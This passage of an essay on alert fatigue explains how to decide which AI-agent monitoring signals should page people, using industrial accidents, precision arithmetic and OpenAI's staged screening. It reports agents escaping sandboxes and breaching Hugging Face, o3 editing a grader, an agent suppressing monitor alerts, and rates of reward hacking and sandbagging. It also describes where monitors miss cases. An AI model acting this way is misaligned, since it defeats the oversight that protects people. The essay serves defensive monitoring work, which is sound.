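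The Coast Guard describes another safety device, on the control panel for the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well in an emergency. The panel was pressurized with air to keep gas out. If someone opened its doors and the pressure fell, the device cut the panel's power and the crew had to restart it. The device was reacting correctly to an open door, but the crew left it permanently bypassed because it shut the panel down when they didn't need it to. A colleague told the chief electrician that it had been that way for five years and that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

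Management explains why the alarms stayed off. Annoyance can explain why someone disabled a warning one night, but not why it was still off 30 months later, after two official evaluations. At Guam, the temporary change had no end date and no documented owner. On Deepwater Horizon, if Williams's account is correct, supervisors refused a direct request to restore the alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) reports his testimony that other key safety systems had also been off, some for months or years, and that maintenance was long overdue. A crew working among so much broken equipment may have come to see an inhibited alarm as normal.

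Frequent nuisance alarms don't always lead people to disable the system. When the FAA checked its other altitude warning systems after the Guam crash, it found that Aspen, Colorado, and Palm Springs, California, were also getting numerous alarms. According to the NTSB chronology, those sites were getting help to reduce the alarms, which means their warnings were still on.

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often this happens, because investigators write them only when something has gone badly wrong. An alarm that someone disabled for years without harm will seldom appear in one. The FAA learned of two such cases only because the crash at Guam led it to check its warning systems. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, nobody had adapted the warning to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites also found that the system was blocking alerts in an area around Florence, South Carolina.

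Hindsight also makes a disabled alarm look more important than it may have been. Richard Nagareda, a law professor quoted by PBS, said of the lawsuits against Transocean that once a plaintiff can identify something someone could have done, people readily believe the accident was preventable.

Observations of ordinary use avoid some of this bias. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, checked the settings of cars brought in for servicing and found that drivers left lane-departure warnings on much less often than front-crash warnings in similar cars. A driver who crosses a line on purpose without signalling gets an accurate warning that she doesn't need, and this may happen several times on one journey, whereas front-crash warnings should be rarer. The difference fits the idea that people turn off nuisance alarms, and perhaps repeated ones. But the settings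 don't show why drivers chose them, and drivers may value a warning about a collision more than one about a painted line.

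## Deciding which events should page a person

At Guam and on Deepwater Horizon, people silenced alarms that sounded too often and seldom signaled danger. A company that monitors AI agents can try to avoid this by deciding in advance which events should page a person, and that decision has to start with how rare real trouble is.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and 10 of them need someone to intervene. Its monitor flags 95 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. On an average day, it catches 9.5 real problems and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 percent of its roughly 1,009 alerts are correct. At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 168 hours to review, a full day's work for 21 people.

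The 1 percent is the monitor's *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless sessions that it flags. People easily confuse this with the share of alerts that are false, which here is 99 percent. The two differ because the company has about 10,000 harmless sessions for every one that needs intervention. Someone who sees the 1 percent and expects 99 out of 100 alerts to be right has committed the *base-rate fallacy*.

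Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that looks for attackers on computer systems. He argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits such software. The formula for precision shows why:

precision = (*r* × *b*) / (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *b* is the base rate, *f* is the false-positive rate and *r* is *recall*, the share of real problems that the monitor catches. When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator, which represents false alarms, is much larger than the first. The table changes one number at a time, starting from the example.

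| Sessions needing intervention, per 100,000 | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts a day | Share correct | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 10 | 100% | 1% | 1,010 | 1.0% | 168 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.5% | 509 | 1.9% | 85 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.0095% | 19 | 50% | 3 |
| 2,000 | 95% | 1% | 2,880 | 66% | 480 |

Raising recall to 100% would barely change precision, while halving the false-positive rate would double it. For half the alerts to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

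The last row uses a base rate of 2 percent, which is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of evading a monitor in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding agent sessions, and severe cases of misrepresenting success were about as common. At that rate, two out of three of the same monitor's alerts are correct, but reviewing them takes nearly three times as long because there are so many real cases to read.

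Precision can also be far lower, at roughly a hundredth of the level in the example. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large security operation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts, or one in 10,000, were linked to true attacks.

### How well AI models audit agents' logs

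*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports a pilot test of whether AI models could find misbehaviour in the logs of other AI agents. The test covered *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats or exploits a loophole to get a good score, and *sandbagging*, in which it deliberately performs worse than it could.

Hall and Thompson took their logs from METR, which evaluates AI models. METR (2025) had collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and people had checked and labelled about a quarter of them. METR's best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the misbehaviour at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 percent of the sandbagging.

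In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. It noticed that it shared a software package with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a catch rate of about 98 percent for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is a precision of 40 percent. A monitor with 98 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate reaches that precision only if about 3 percent of sessions involve misbehaviour. If 10 out of 100,000 daily sessions do, the same monitor raises about 5,000 false alarms a day for ten real catches.

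Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested don't seem feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but found them extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. False alarms are tolerable in an estimate because a researcher can check a sample and correct the total, but identifying a page as false afterwards doesn't undo waking the engineer.

These results may also overstate how well the monitors work. METR produced its sandbagging examples by instructing a model to misbehave and then removing mentions of those instructions from the model's reasoning. METR warns that the examples are often obvious and that an agent might be subtler in practice.

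The data also can't show whether a monitor is accurate enough to page people. METR's reviewers confirmed 1,014 transcripts as harmless. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.0095 percent of sessions would probably flag none of those, but many monitors with a false-positive rate several times higher would also flag none. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was that low, a developer would have to run the monitor on about 31,500 harmless sessions without one false alarm. METR presumes another 8,229 transcripts in its collection are harmless, but it expects about 6 percent of those labels to be wrong, far too many for this purpose.

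Some specialised detectors perform better. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tested detectors that look for reward hacking while a model writes code, and the best of those it compared at a 1 percent false-positive rate caught 98 percent of the shortcuts. Another caught 92 percent overall but only 71 percent when the agent could edit the tests, so overall recall can hide a weakness. A 1 percent false-positive rate is still about 100 times the rate needed in the worked example.

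### Precision against recall

Developers can usually increase precision by accepting lower recall. Raising the score needed to trigger an alert reduces false alarms but also misses more real problems. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found this trade-off between misses and false alarms in most of the AI monitors it tested.

A company can use more than one threshold, paging someone only for the highest scores, putting the next band in a queue and logging the rest. The paging threshold needs high precision because each false page interrupts someone. The queue can be more inclusive because a reader can skim it in working hours. A problem that scores just below the paging threshold may still get a response, but a later one.

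Before setting either threshold, the company has to decide what counts as a correct alert. Ndichu and colleagues describe research by Alahmadi and others in which security analysts said their decisions got worse under a steady load of false positives. But an analyst may call any alert that wasted her time a "false positive", including one that accurately reported something harmless. Many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from OpenAI's system for reviewing coding agents came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing it. A developer might count those alerts as successes even if the people reviewing them considered them a nuisance.

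People can also disagree about what counts as the behaviour. A human who checked a sample of the labels in *HACKTRACE* disagreed with the judge that had assigned them in nine cases. Only two were plain false positives. In five, the agent had edited the test file and the human didn't count this as a shortcut, and the other two were borderline. A better detector wouldn't settle those seven cases, because the people involved had not agreed on what they were looking for.

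For paging, it is most useful to count an alert as correct only if somebody needed to intervene, which is the strict definition in the worked example. By that standard, a monitor can recognise every forbidden download and still have a precision near zero if the system blocks them all.

### How much people can review

People can often review only a small number of alerts. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026) reports that human reviewers at Anthropic get through roughly thirty summaries a week from the system that monitors the company's internal coding agents. The monitor in the worked example produces about 7,000 alerts a week. If reviewers picked thirty at random, they would have about a three-in-four chance of finding no real problem. Even the stricter monitor, half of whose alerts are correct, produces about 130 a week.

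Other fields set explicit limits on this load. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, limit the number of incidents in an on-call shift. EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, two guides to alarm management in chemical plants and similar sites, give targets for the rate at which alarms reach an operator. An engineer may need hours to find and fix the cause of an incident, so a cap on incidents leaves her time for that work after the page. A plant operator is already awake and watching the process at a panel, so a limit on the alarm rate mainly gives him time to take in each alarm before the next one sounds.

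A person who gets pages about AI agents at night is more like the engineer. If she has to read a long transcript to find out what an agent did, an alarm rate that suits a control room would probably be far too high for her. The stricter monitor in the example would page her 19 times a day, or about once every 75 minutes, which would keep her from sleeping even though half of the pages would be correct.

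A team can therefore set its paging threshold according to how many pages it can handle. It might measure how long its members take to handle a typical page properly, including the follow-up, decide how many pages one shift can handle, and raise the threshold until the expected number is within that limit. The threshold will depend on the team, and it needs revising when the number of sessions grows. If the company doubles its sessions to 200,000 and nothing else changes, the number of pages also doubles.

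### Page, queue or log

For each type of event, a company can page someone, add the event to a queue that someone reads the next working day, or record it in a log that nobody reads entry by entry. The following procedure sorts events by their severity, whether a person can act, and how fast the harm grows.

1. Write down what the recipient would do, such as stopping a training run or revoking a password. If no one could do anything useful about a single event of this type, log it.
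2. Estimate how much worse things would be if she did it the next working day instead of now. If the answer is "hardly at all", put the event in the queue.
3. If delay would do serious harm, multiply that harm by the chance that an alert of this type is correct. Page someone if the result is greater than the cost of a page.
4. Add up the expected pages from all event types. If there are more than the team can answer, raise thresholds, make the software contain some events automatically, or move the least urgent events to the queue.

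The first step often reveals an organisational problem. According to Help Net Security, an Oxford and SaferAI analysis found that published safety documents name no person or team with the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Someone at each company may well have that power, but if the engineer on call doesn't know who it is, she will spend the first part of an emergency finding out.

In the second step, severity means the harm that delay would add, which can differ greatly from the total harm. Suppose an agent has deleted a database and the system has already shut the agent down. If the backup is intact and nobody needs the data before morning, the repair can wait. A leaked password is more urgent, because a thief could use it at any moment. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed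 sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. A next-day queue could have left that data exposed all night.

Some harm happens too quickly for a page to prevent. According to Help Net Security's June article, OpenAI's monitor reviewed internal coding sessions about 30 minutes after they ended. A page from such a monitor would come too late to prevent damage that an agent finishes in five minutes, so a developer who wants to prevent it has to block the action.

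The third step adapts the earlier calculation of whether a page is worth answering. If a broken night costs the equivalent of $100 and 0.94 percent of alerts are correct, each real problem found costs the company about $10,600 in broken nights. Paging makes sense only if waiting until morning would add more harm than that. If half the alerts are correct, the figure falls to $200. These costs are invented and the harm will usually be a guess, but the calculation shows how much harm a delay must add to justify paging when few alerts are correct.

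Events in the queue and the log still need some attention. Nobody can read 1,000 queued alerts a day, so the team might read the highest-scoring ones and a small random sample of the others, or have another AI model screen the whole queue first. For logged events, someone can chart the daily count and look into sudden changes.

### Four events

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment where an agent can run code without reaching anything outside. If an agent gets out, someone should be paged, because the agent may reach another system every minute and a responder can cut off its network access and revoke any passwords it found. OpenAI's breach in September 2026 was of this kind. Software should also pause the agent automatically if it can, but someone should still be paged because the agent may already have copied files or left a program running elsewhere. The page should require some evidence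 of outside contact, such as a connection to an unknown address. If an agent only mentions escaping in its reasoning, the event can go in the queue.

A single blocked network request should normally go in the log, because the system has already refused it and agents doing ordinary work will often request things they can't have. The agent's next action may matter more. OpenAI disclosed a case in which it had asked an agent to summarise public data on medical spending. When the Australian Medicare website denied the agent access by one route, the agent tried another. Chetan Arora of Monash University, quoted in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, said the system should have treated this as "a red flag, not routine background noise".

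A rule could follow Arora's advice by counting different routes instead of attempts. An agent that retries the same address fifty times probably has a badly written loop, so logging it is enough. An agent that tries a second route to the same forbidden data could go in the queue, and if one gets through, the system should page someone. Arora also warned that monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic. Someone has to search several days of logs to find those.

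Suspected test-gaming, such as an agent editing the tests meant to check its code, belongs in the queue or the log because it is too common to page anyone about. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the chance of cheating on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok. Rates in everyday use may be quite different, but most cases will be no worse by morning, when the person who owns the code can reject it.

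A training run might justify a quicker response. If the model earns reward for gaming its tests, each hour of training may strengthen the habit, and the company is paying for the computing time. One suspected case is still weak evidence, but a sharp rise in the share of flagged attempts is much stronger evidence. The monitoring system could respond to such a rise by sending one alert to the person running the training while she is at work, or by paging her if the run would otherwise continue all weekend.

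The last event is a monitor that has stopped reporting, which looks the same as a monitor with nothing to report. While the monitor is down, a sandbox escape wouldn't page anyone, so the outage deserves the same urgency as the most serious event the monitor is supposed to catch. If the monitor only supplies a weekly chart, the repair can wait until morning. Waiting a few minutes before paging would avoid pages for routine restarts. A company could also suspend the agents automatically whenever their monitor fails, so that an outage at night would only mean some lost work.

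OpenAI's practice seems to be narrower. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), only events at P0, the company's highest severity level, page its security team immediately. OpenAI gave a lower rating to a case in which an agent had suppressed a monitor's alerts, so the monitor kept recording findings but no human heard about them. The lower rating is understandable in hindsight, because the agent turned out to be doing ordinary engineering work. But nobody could have learned that from the missing alerts, and a paging rule has to work before anyone investigates.

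### If the catastrophe is bad enough

One might object that the third step gives the wrong answer for the worst events. If an AI system could cause a disaster that killed thousands of people, a delayed response could do so much harm that even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would justify waking someone. By that reasoning, a company should accept any number of false pages.

The calculation does imply this if the engineer responds to every page equally well. But she has limited time, and her response is likely to get worse as false pages accumulate. If she doesn't read a page, it won't help her catch even a serious event. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

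In the worked example, limited review time is enough on its own to answer the objection. Suppose one person has eight hours and needs ten minutes per alert, so she can review 48. If she gets 1,009 alerts and can't tell which look worst, she will on average find fewer than one real problem every two days. Now suppose the company raises the threshold until the monitor catches only 30 percent of real problems and wrongly flags 0.04 percent of harmless sessions. She gets 43 alerts, reviews them all and finds three real problems a day, more than six times as many as before, even though the monitor is much less sensitive.

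The objection is still a good argument for spending more. The 168 hours of daily review in the example would take about 30 full-time staff, allowing for weekends, and a large AI developer could afford that to prevent a disaster. The staff would read a queue during their shifts, which is very different from waking an engineer 1,009 times. But they would still get tired of alerts if 99 percent of them were false. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71 percent of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, though alerts are surely not the only cause.

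Automatic containment is another way to act on weak evidence. Software can pause every session the monitor flags, however many there are. In the example, this would wrongly interrupt 1 percent of sessions. That might be acceptable for agents with access to dangerous systems but infuriating for people using other agents. Someone would also have to decide when each paused session could continue, so the company would need a fast way to release the harmless ones.

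It is also hard to judge monitors for rare catastrophes by their precision. A monitor for something that has never happened has no correct alerts in its record, so it may look like a waste of time. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis warns that companies trim monitoring rules that have never flagged anything real. A company should judge such a rule by whether it catches staged examples and whether its false pages are few enough that people still open them.

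## Screening flags with AI before a person is paged

A company whose monitor raises too many false alarms can have other AI systems check the flags before paging anyone. It can then tune the first monitor to catch nearly everything, because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but disturbs nobody. OpenAI described such a system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, with up to four automated stages that examine an agent's activity before a person is alerted.

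### From probe to person

The first stage uses *activation probes*, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the probes inspect activity at every token (a word or part of one). According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, even if that meant false alarms. The probes filter out activity that shows no sign of trouble, so the slower and more expensive stages don't have to process it.

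OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5 percent of the traffic that the probes did not flag, because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the later stages received only flagged traffic, they could identify the probes' false alarms but not their misses. Suppose the probes miss 100 cases of some mild deception in a day. The sample will contain about five, and if the next stage recognises all five, OpenAI can multiply by 20 to estimate how many the probes missed.

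The second stage is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, tool use and *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Because this reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, it can dismiss activity that only resembles trouble, such as an agent discussing stolen passwords because someone asked for a training course on them. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer.

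If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to test what happened. Deleting a folder, for example, may look destructive until the investigator finds that the user asked for it three hours earlier.

OpenAI uses separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that call for intervention, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. This should keep many nuisance alarms away from the people on call. There may be many such alarms. A Google DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, and Diario TI (2026), in a comparison of monitoring at three AI companies, reports that most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile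 intent.

The fourth stage applies to sensitive workloads, including evaluations, reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents. If a transcript shows that an agent tried to contact a forbidden address, for example, the network log shows whether the connection succeeded. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For workloads without this stage, the investigator at the third stage can alert responders directly.

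### What several stages can achieve

OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate how much the stages could remove. The company from the previous section has 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of which need intervention. In this example, the probes flag 99 percent of the real problems and 10 percent of the harmless sessions, and the company adds a random 5 percent of the sessions they don't flag. The reviewer and the investigator each pass on 95 percent of the real problems and 5 percent of the harmless sessions they receive. The comparison with network logs passes on 95 percent of the real problems and 20 percent of the harmless sessions.

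| Stage | Sessions received per day | Real problems among them |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 100,000 | 10 |
| Model reviewer | 14,508 | 9.9 |
| Investigating agent | 734 | 9.4 |
| Comparison with logs | 45 | 8.9 |
| Person | 16 | 8.5 |

More than half of the 16 alerts are correct, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each can finish in under three hours. With the single monitor in the earlier example, she got 1,009 alerts and, working eight-hour shifts, found fewer than one real problem every two days. The staged system flags a smaller share of the real problems than that monitor did, but she finds far more of them because she can read every alert.

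The result depends on the stages making different mistakes. If the investigator tends to make the same mistakes as the reviewer, both may flag the same harmless sessions. If it dismissed only half of the reviewer's false alarms, instead of the 95 percent assumed in the table, the person would get about 81 alerts a day, and only about one in ten would be correct. Adding stages is therefore most useful when each one has new evidence, as the last does when it checks the network logs.

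Screening also costs money. In August, Help Net Security put the extra computing at an estimated 20 percent of what the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varied between workloads.

### When OpenAI pages people

According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledges that even with this screening, false alarms prevent it from keeping notifications on around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from other traffic can notify people only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, for which notifications are off.

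The stated reason is therefore false alarms. Diario TI does not mention staff being tired, ignoring pages or asking for relief. OpenAI may have set the limits before anyone began responding less well, which would be a sensible use of a restricted number of pages. The article also gives no separate reason for turning Codex notifications off completely when other traffic can still notify people during the day.

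OpenAI still monitors Codex traffic, so its investigators can find problems there. But if nobody is notified of a finding, it helps only when somebody looks at it. Working hours from nine to six on weekdays cover 45 of the 168 hours in a week, and agents can run for all 168.

The limits could weaken a rule that OpenAI announced in August. Help Net Security reported that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a likely violation of a critical security boundary reached staff, they were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Pausing when in doubt is cautious, but the rule depends on someone seeing the alert, and at night that may happen only for alerts about frontier training.

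By October OpenAI was working on a safeguard to cover this gap. It would automatically pause the activity if nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. In September the company had recommended something similar for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposed system that would alert an on-call person and pause the affected run. The September recommendations did not extend to models that employees or customers were already using.

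In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a monitoring system can itself order a job to stop, and Control Room then refuses the job's requests for more output from a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this takes effect within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. Most of the delay in an emergency will therefore come earlier, while the monitors detect the problem and a person or system decides what to do.

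If software makes that decision, a false alarm wastes research time but wakes nobody. It's unclear how much time would be lost. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how many false alerts have led to interventions. If false alarms often stop researchers' computing jobs, the researchers may want the automatic stops switched off, much as Guam's controllers wanted relief from their altitude warning.

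### The July and September incidents

OpenAI's evidence that the expanded monitoring works includes self-reported figures from a replay of one incident and from the response to another.

In July 2026, agents running an internal research model were being evaluated on their hacking ability when they escaped from an environment that should have isolated them from the internet. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained credentials for its platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

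OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on those evaluations, so they sent no alerts. The incident was a failure of coverage and is not evidence of alert fatigue.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of this reconstruction. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring in response to this incident, so the replay is an easier test than a new kind of escape would be.

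The replay measures when an alert would go out, which may be well before anyone reads it. The July agents were in an evaluation, and if evaluations fall under the working-hours limit, an alert sent at 6 p.m. on a Friday might have waited 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. The 30-hour lead could have run out on Saturday night. If the alert had gone out on a Tuesday morning, responders would have had plenty of time.

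The September incident is better evidence about how people respond, because a person began reviewing the model's escape within 18 minutes. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, dates the escape to 20 September, a Sunday, which makes the quick response impressive.

But the model was in a training run, and frontier training is the only area where OpenAI's system can page people at any hour. If the limits reported in October already applied, a similar escape during an employee's use of Codex would not have paged anyone. The September figures therefore show how quickly OpenAI can respond where paging is on and can't be extended to the rest of its monitoring.

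### Reviewing agents after the fact

OpenAI's system was simpler in March 2026, when Tarre described it. A single monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read coding sessions after they ended. It raised roughly 1,000 alerts, which one person could review in about four working weeks at ten minutes each. At the same pace, reading even 10 million of the tens of millions of runs it covered would take more than 800 years of full-time work.

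This saves a lot of time, but the March figures don't include the share of alerts that were correct or the number of problems the monitor missed. A monitor that flagged 1,000 runs at random would have saved as much time. The March account gives counts of alerts and the October account gives response times, so we can't tell from them whether the extra stages made the screening more accurate.

The reviews seem to have become more frequent. NDTV Profit reports that for Codex and frontier reinforcement learning, the reviewer now checks an agent at the end of each turn, when it hands back control. It also checks whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would matter most for agents that work for hours on one instruction.

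Anthropic's system is slower. According to Diario TI, the company's August 2026 risk report describes automated monitors that review transcripts of internal use after the fact. In October METR, the organisation whose transcripts Hall and Thompson used, reviewed the report's account of misalignment and found that human review lagged by days. Help Net Security has reported that Anthropic's reviewers read about thirty summaries a week from its coding monitor, so the lag may come from a shortage of reviewers' time rather than alert fatigue.

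A delay of several days does little harm if the purpose is to learn how often models misbehave, but it is far too long if a person has to stop an agent that is still running. METR concluded that the risk was low, and attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards. Slow review may therefore be tolerable with current models but become dangerous with more capable ones.

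One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July, and the company detected it on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Diario TI, which cites the security news site *The Hacker News*. The dates don't show which part of the process was slow. A monitor may have missed the report, a monitor may have flagged it but nobody read the flag, or no monitor may have looked at the session.

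Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2 percent of it, so a monitor never looks at the other 99.8 percent. That traffic included incidents in which Anthropic's models accessed real systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's 5 percent sample, by contrast, is a second look at activity that the probes have already examined.

### Errors the models share

A screening model may misjudge an action for the same reason the agent did. Developers often train their models on similar data and with similar methods, so two models from one company may interpret an ambiguous instruction the same way. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A screening model that interpreted the instruction the same way would classify the action as compliant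 and dismiss the flag.

METR found that in an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 percent when it could not. The monitor may have been too easily persuaded, and Diario TI suggests that reasoning that justifies an action can mislead a monitor. But this was a single incident, and many of the actions flagged at the higher rate may have been harmless, so it doesn't follow that monitors should generally ignore the reasoning. The reasoning can also be excellent evidence, such as when a model writes down a plan to cheat. A developer could run one reviewer with the reasoning and one without it, and send their disagreements to an investigator, but this would use more computing power and probably raise more false alarms.

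Using a different model as the monitor might also help, though it can mean using a weaker one. Anthropic's monitors are less capable than the models they watch. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but said this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. A capable model from another company might share fewer errors with the agent, but the developer would have to let a competitor's model read its internal transcripts.

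### Misses that nobody sees

If a tired engineer ignores an alert, a record of it remains, and a colleague may notice that she never answered. But a real problem that an automated stage dismisses never becomes an alert, so her response times and queue length still look good. In the worked example, the stages dismiss 1.5 real problems a day, and she can't detect them from the 16 alerts that reach her.

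The random sample reveals some of these misses, but slowly when the problem is rare. In the example, the probes miss one serious case every ten days. A 5 percent sample would include one of those cases about every 200 days, and the company would learn of it only if every later stage identified it. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of measurement that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long period of observation to detect. Staged cases can test a monitor sooner if they resemble real ones.

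Gaps in coverage also reduce the number of alerts. OpenAI said in March that it was monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later examined the version of the monitor in use until 21 July. They found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. A low number of alerts in those months may therefore partly reflect unreviewed traffic. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws they reported.

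### Trusting the filter too much

Good screening gives people a reason to trust each page, so they should respond faster. It may also lead them to assume that nothing is wrong when no page arrives. Meyer and colleagues called this reliance, and it becomes dangerous when the filter misses problems. A manager who sees two pages a month could conclude that the agents are well behaved and cut the staff who check samples of the dismissed cases.

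People may also accept the filter's explanation too readily when it pages them. An investigator's report can give a newly woken engineer some of the context that the air traffic controllers had from watching their screens, which should help her recognise a false alarm quickly. But she has no independent view of what happened, so she may well dismiss the alert if the report wrongly describes an escape as a routine test.

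OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the version of the monitoring OpenAI offers customers can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep their other safeguards. The guide explains that a flag means an agent's actions need review, and that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed.

Pages to a company's own responders could include the original evidence alongside the investigator's conclusion. An engineer who can see in the network log that an agent reached an unknown address doesn't have to rely on the investigator's judgment that the connection was harmless. Reading the log will add a few minutes per alert, which is manageable at 16 alerts a day but would not have been at 1,009.

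## Grouping repeated signals into one incident

Screening removes false alarms, but an engineer could still receive hundreds of correct pages about one misbehaving agent. Deduplication can prevent this if the software correctly groups signals from the same incident.

### Why one fault sets off many alarms

On 24 July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion. That is about one every 2.4 seconds, too fast for anyone to investigate each one. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, reported the count in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* and concluded that the excessive alarms had made the operators' response less effective.

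One of the faults was a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. A shut valve can set off many alarms because the vessels in a refinery are connected. Liquid collects on one side of the valve, which may trigger a level alarm and then a pressure alarm, while vessels on the other side run low and trigger more. Each alarm would be accurate, but none would show that the valve was the cause. The control screens at Milford Haven also gave no proper overview of the process, so the operators had little help in tracing the alarms to a cause.

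Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. The regulator also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when the operators should have shut it down.

AI agents can similarly trigger many flags from one problem. If an agent loses access to a file it needs, it may retry the connection, look for another copy and ask for wider permissions, and a different rule may flag each of these actions. Two monitors may also flag the same action, one from the agent's transcript and the other from the network log.

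### How few causes there can be

There is more systematic evidence from computer security. In *Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms*, Julisch (2003) studied 16 systems that watched company networks for attacks. He split each system's alarms from 2001 into monthly logs, 192 in all, and used software to group similar alarms. On average, 18 groups covered 90 percent of the alarms in a log.

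One log contained 156,380 alarms, and 13 groups covered 95 percent of them. The two largest groups, with about 108,000 alarms between them, came from a search engine on the company's web servers. The search engine wrote each dot in a web address as "%2E", which the detection software mistook for an attack. But a group of 861 alarms, about half a percent of the total, seemed to come from an outside machine communicating with the company's firewall over a covert channel.

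Julisch then wrote filters that discarded every alarm matching one of the 13 groups, which would have removed 82 percent of the next month's alarms. Across 48 logs from four of the systems, filters based on one month's causes removed an average of 70 percent of the next month's alarms. They worked best where the causes persisted. One system, placed in front of a large company's firewall, mostly reported real attacks, which seldom lasted for months, so its filters usually removed much less.

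These reductions don't show how many alarms a company could safely ignore, because Julisch wrote filters for malicious causes as well as harmless ones. A company that used all 13 would have stopped receiving alarms about the suspected covert channel. His count of causes is also approximate, since he had to assume that all the alarms in a group shared one cause. Still, the result suggests that an AI developer with thousands of flags should look for a few faults behind them before hiring more reviewers.

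### The algorithm

Deduplication software usually doesn't know the cause of a signal, so it relies on the grouping key. The basic procedure is short.

1. Choose the fields that make up the grouping key. For forbidden network connections, they might be the agent's run, the rule it broke and the destination.
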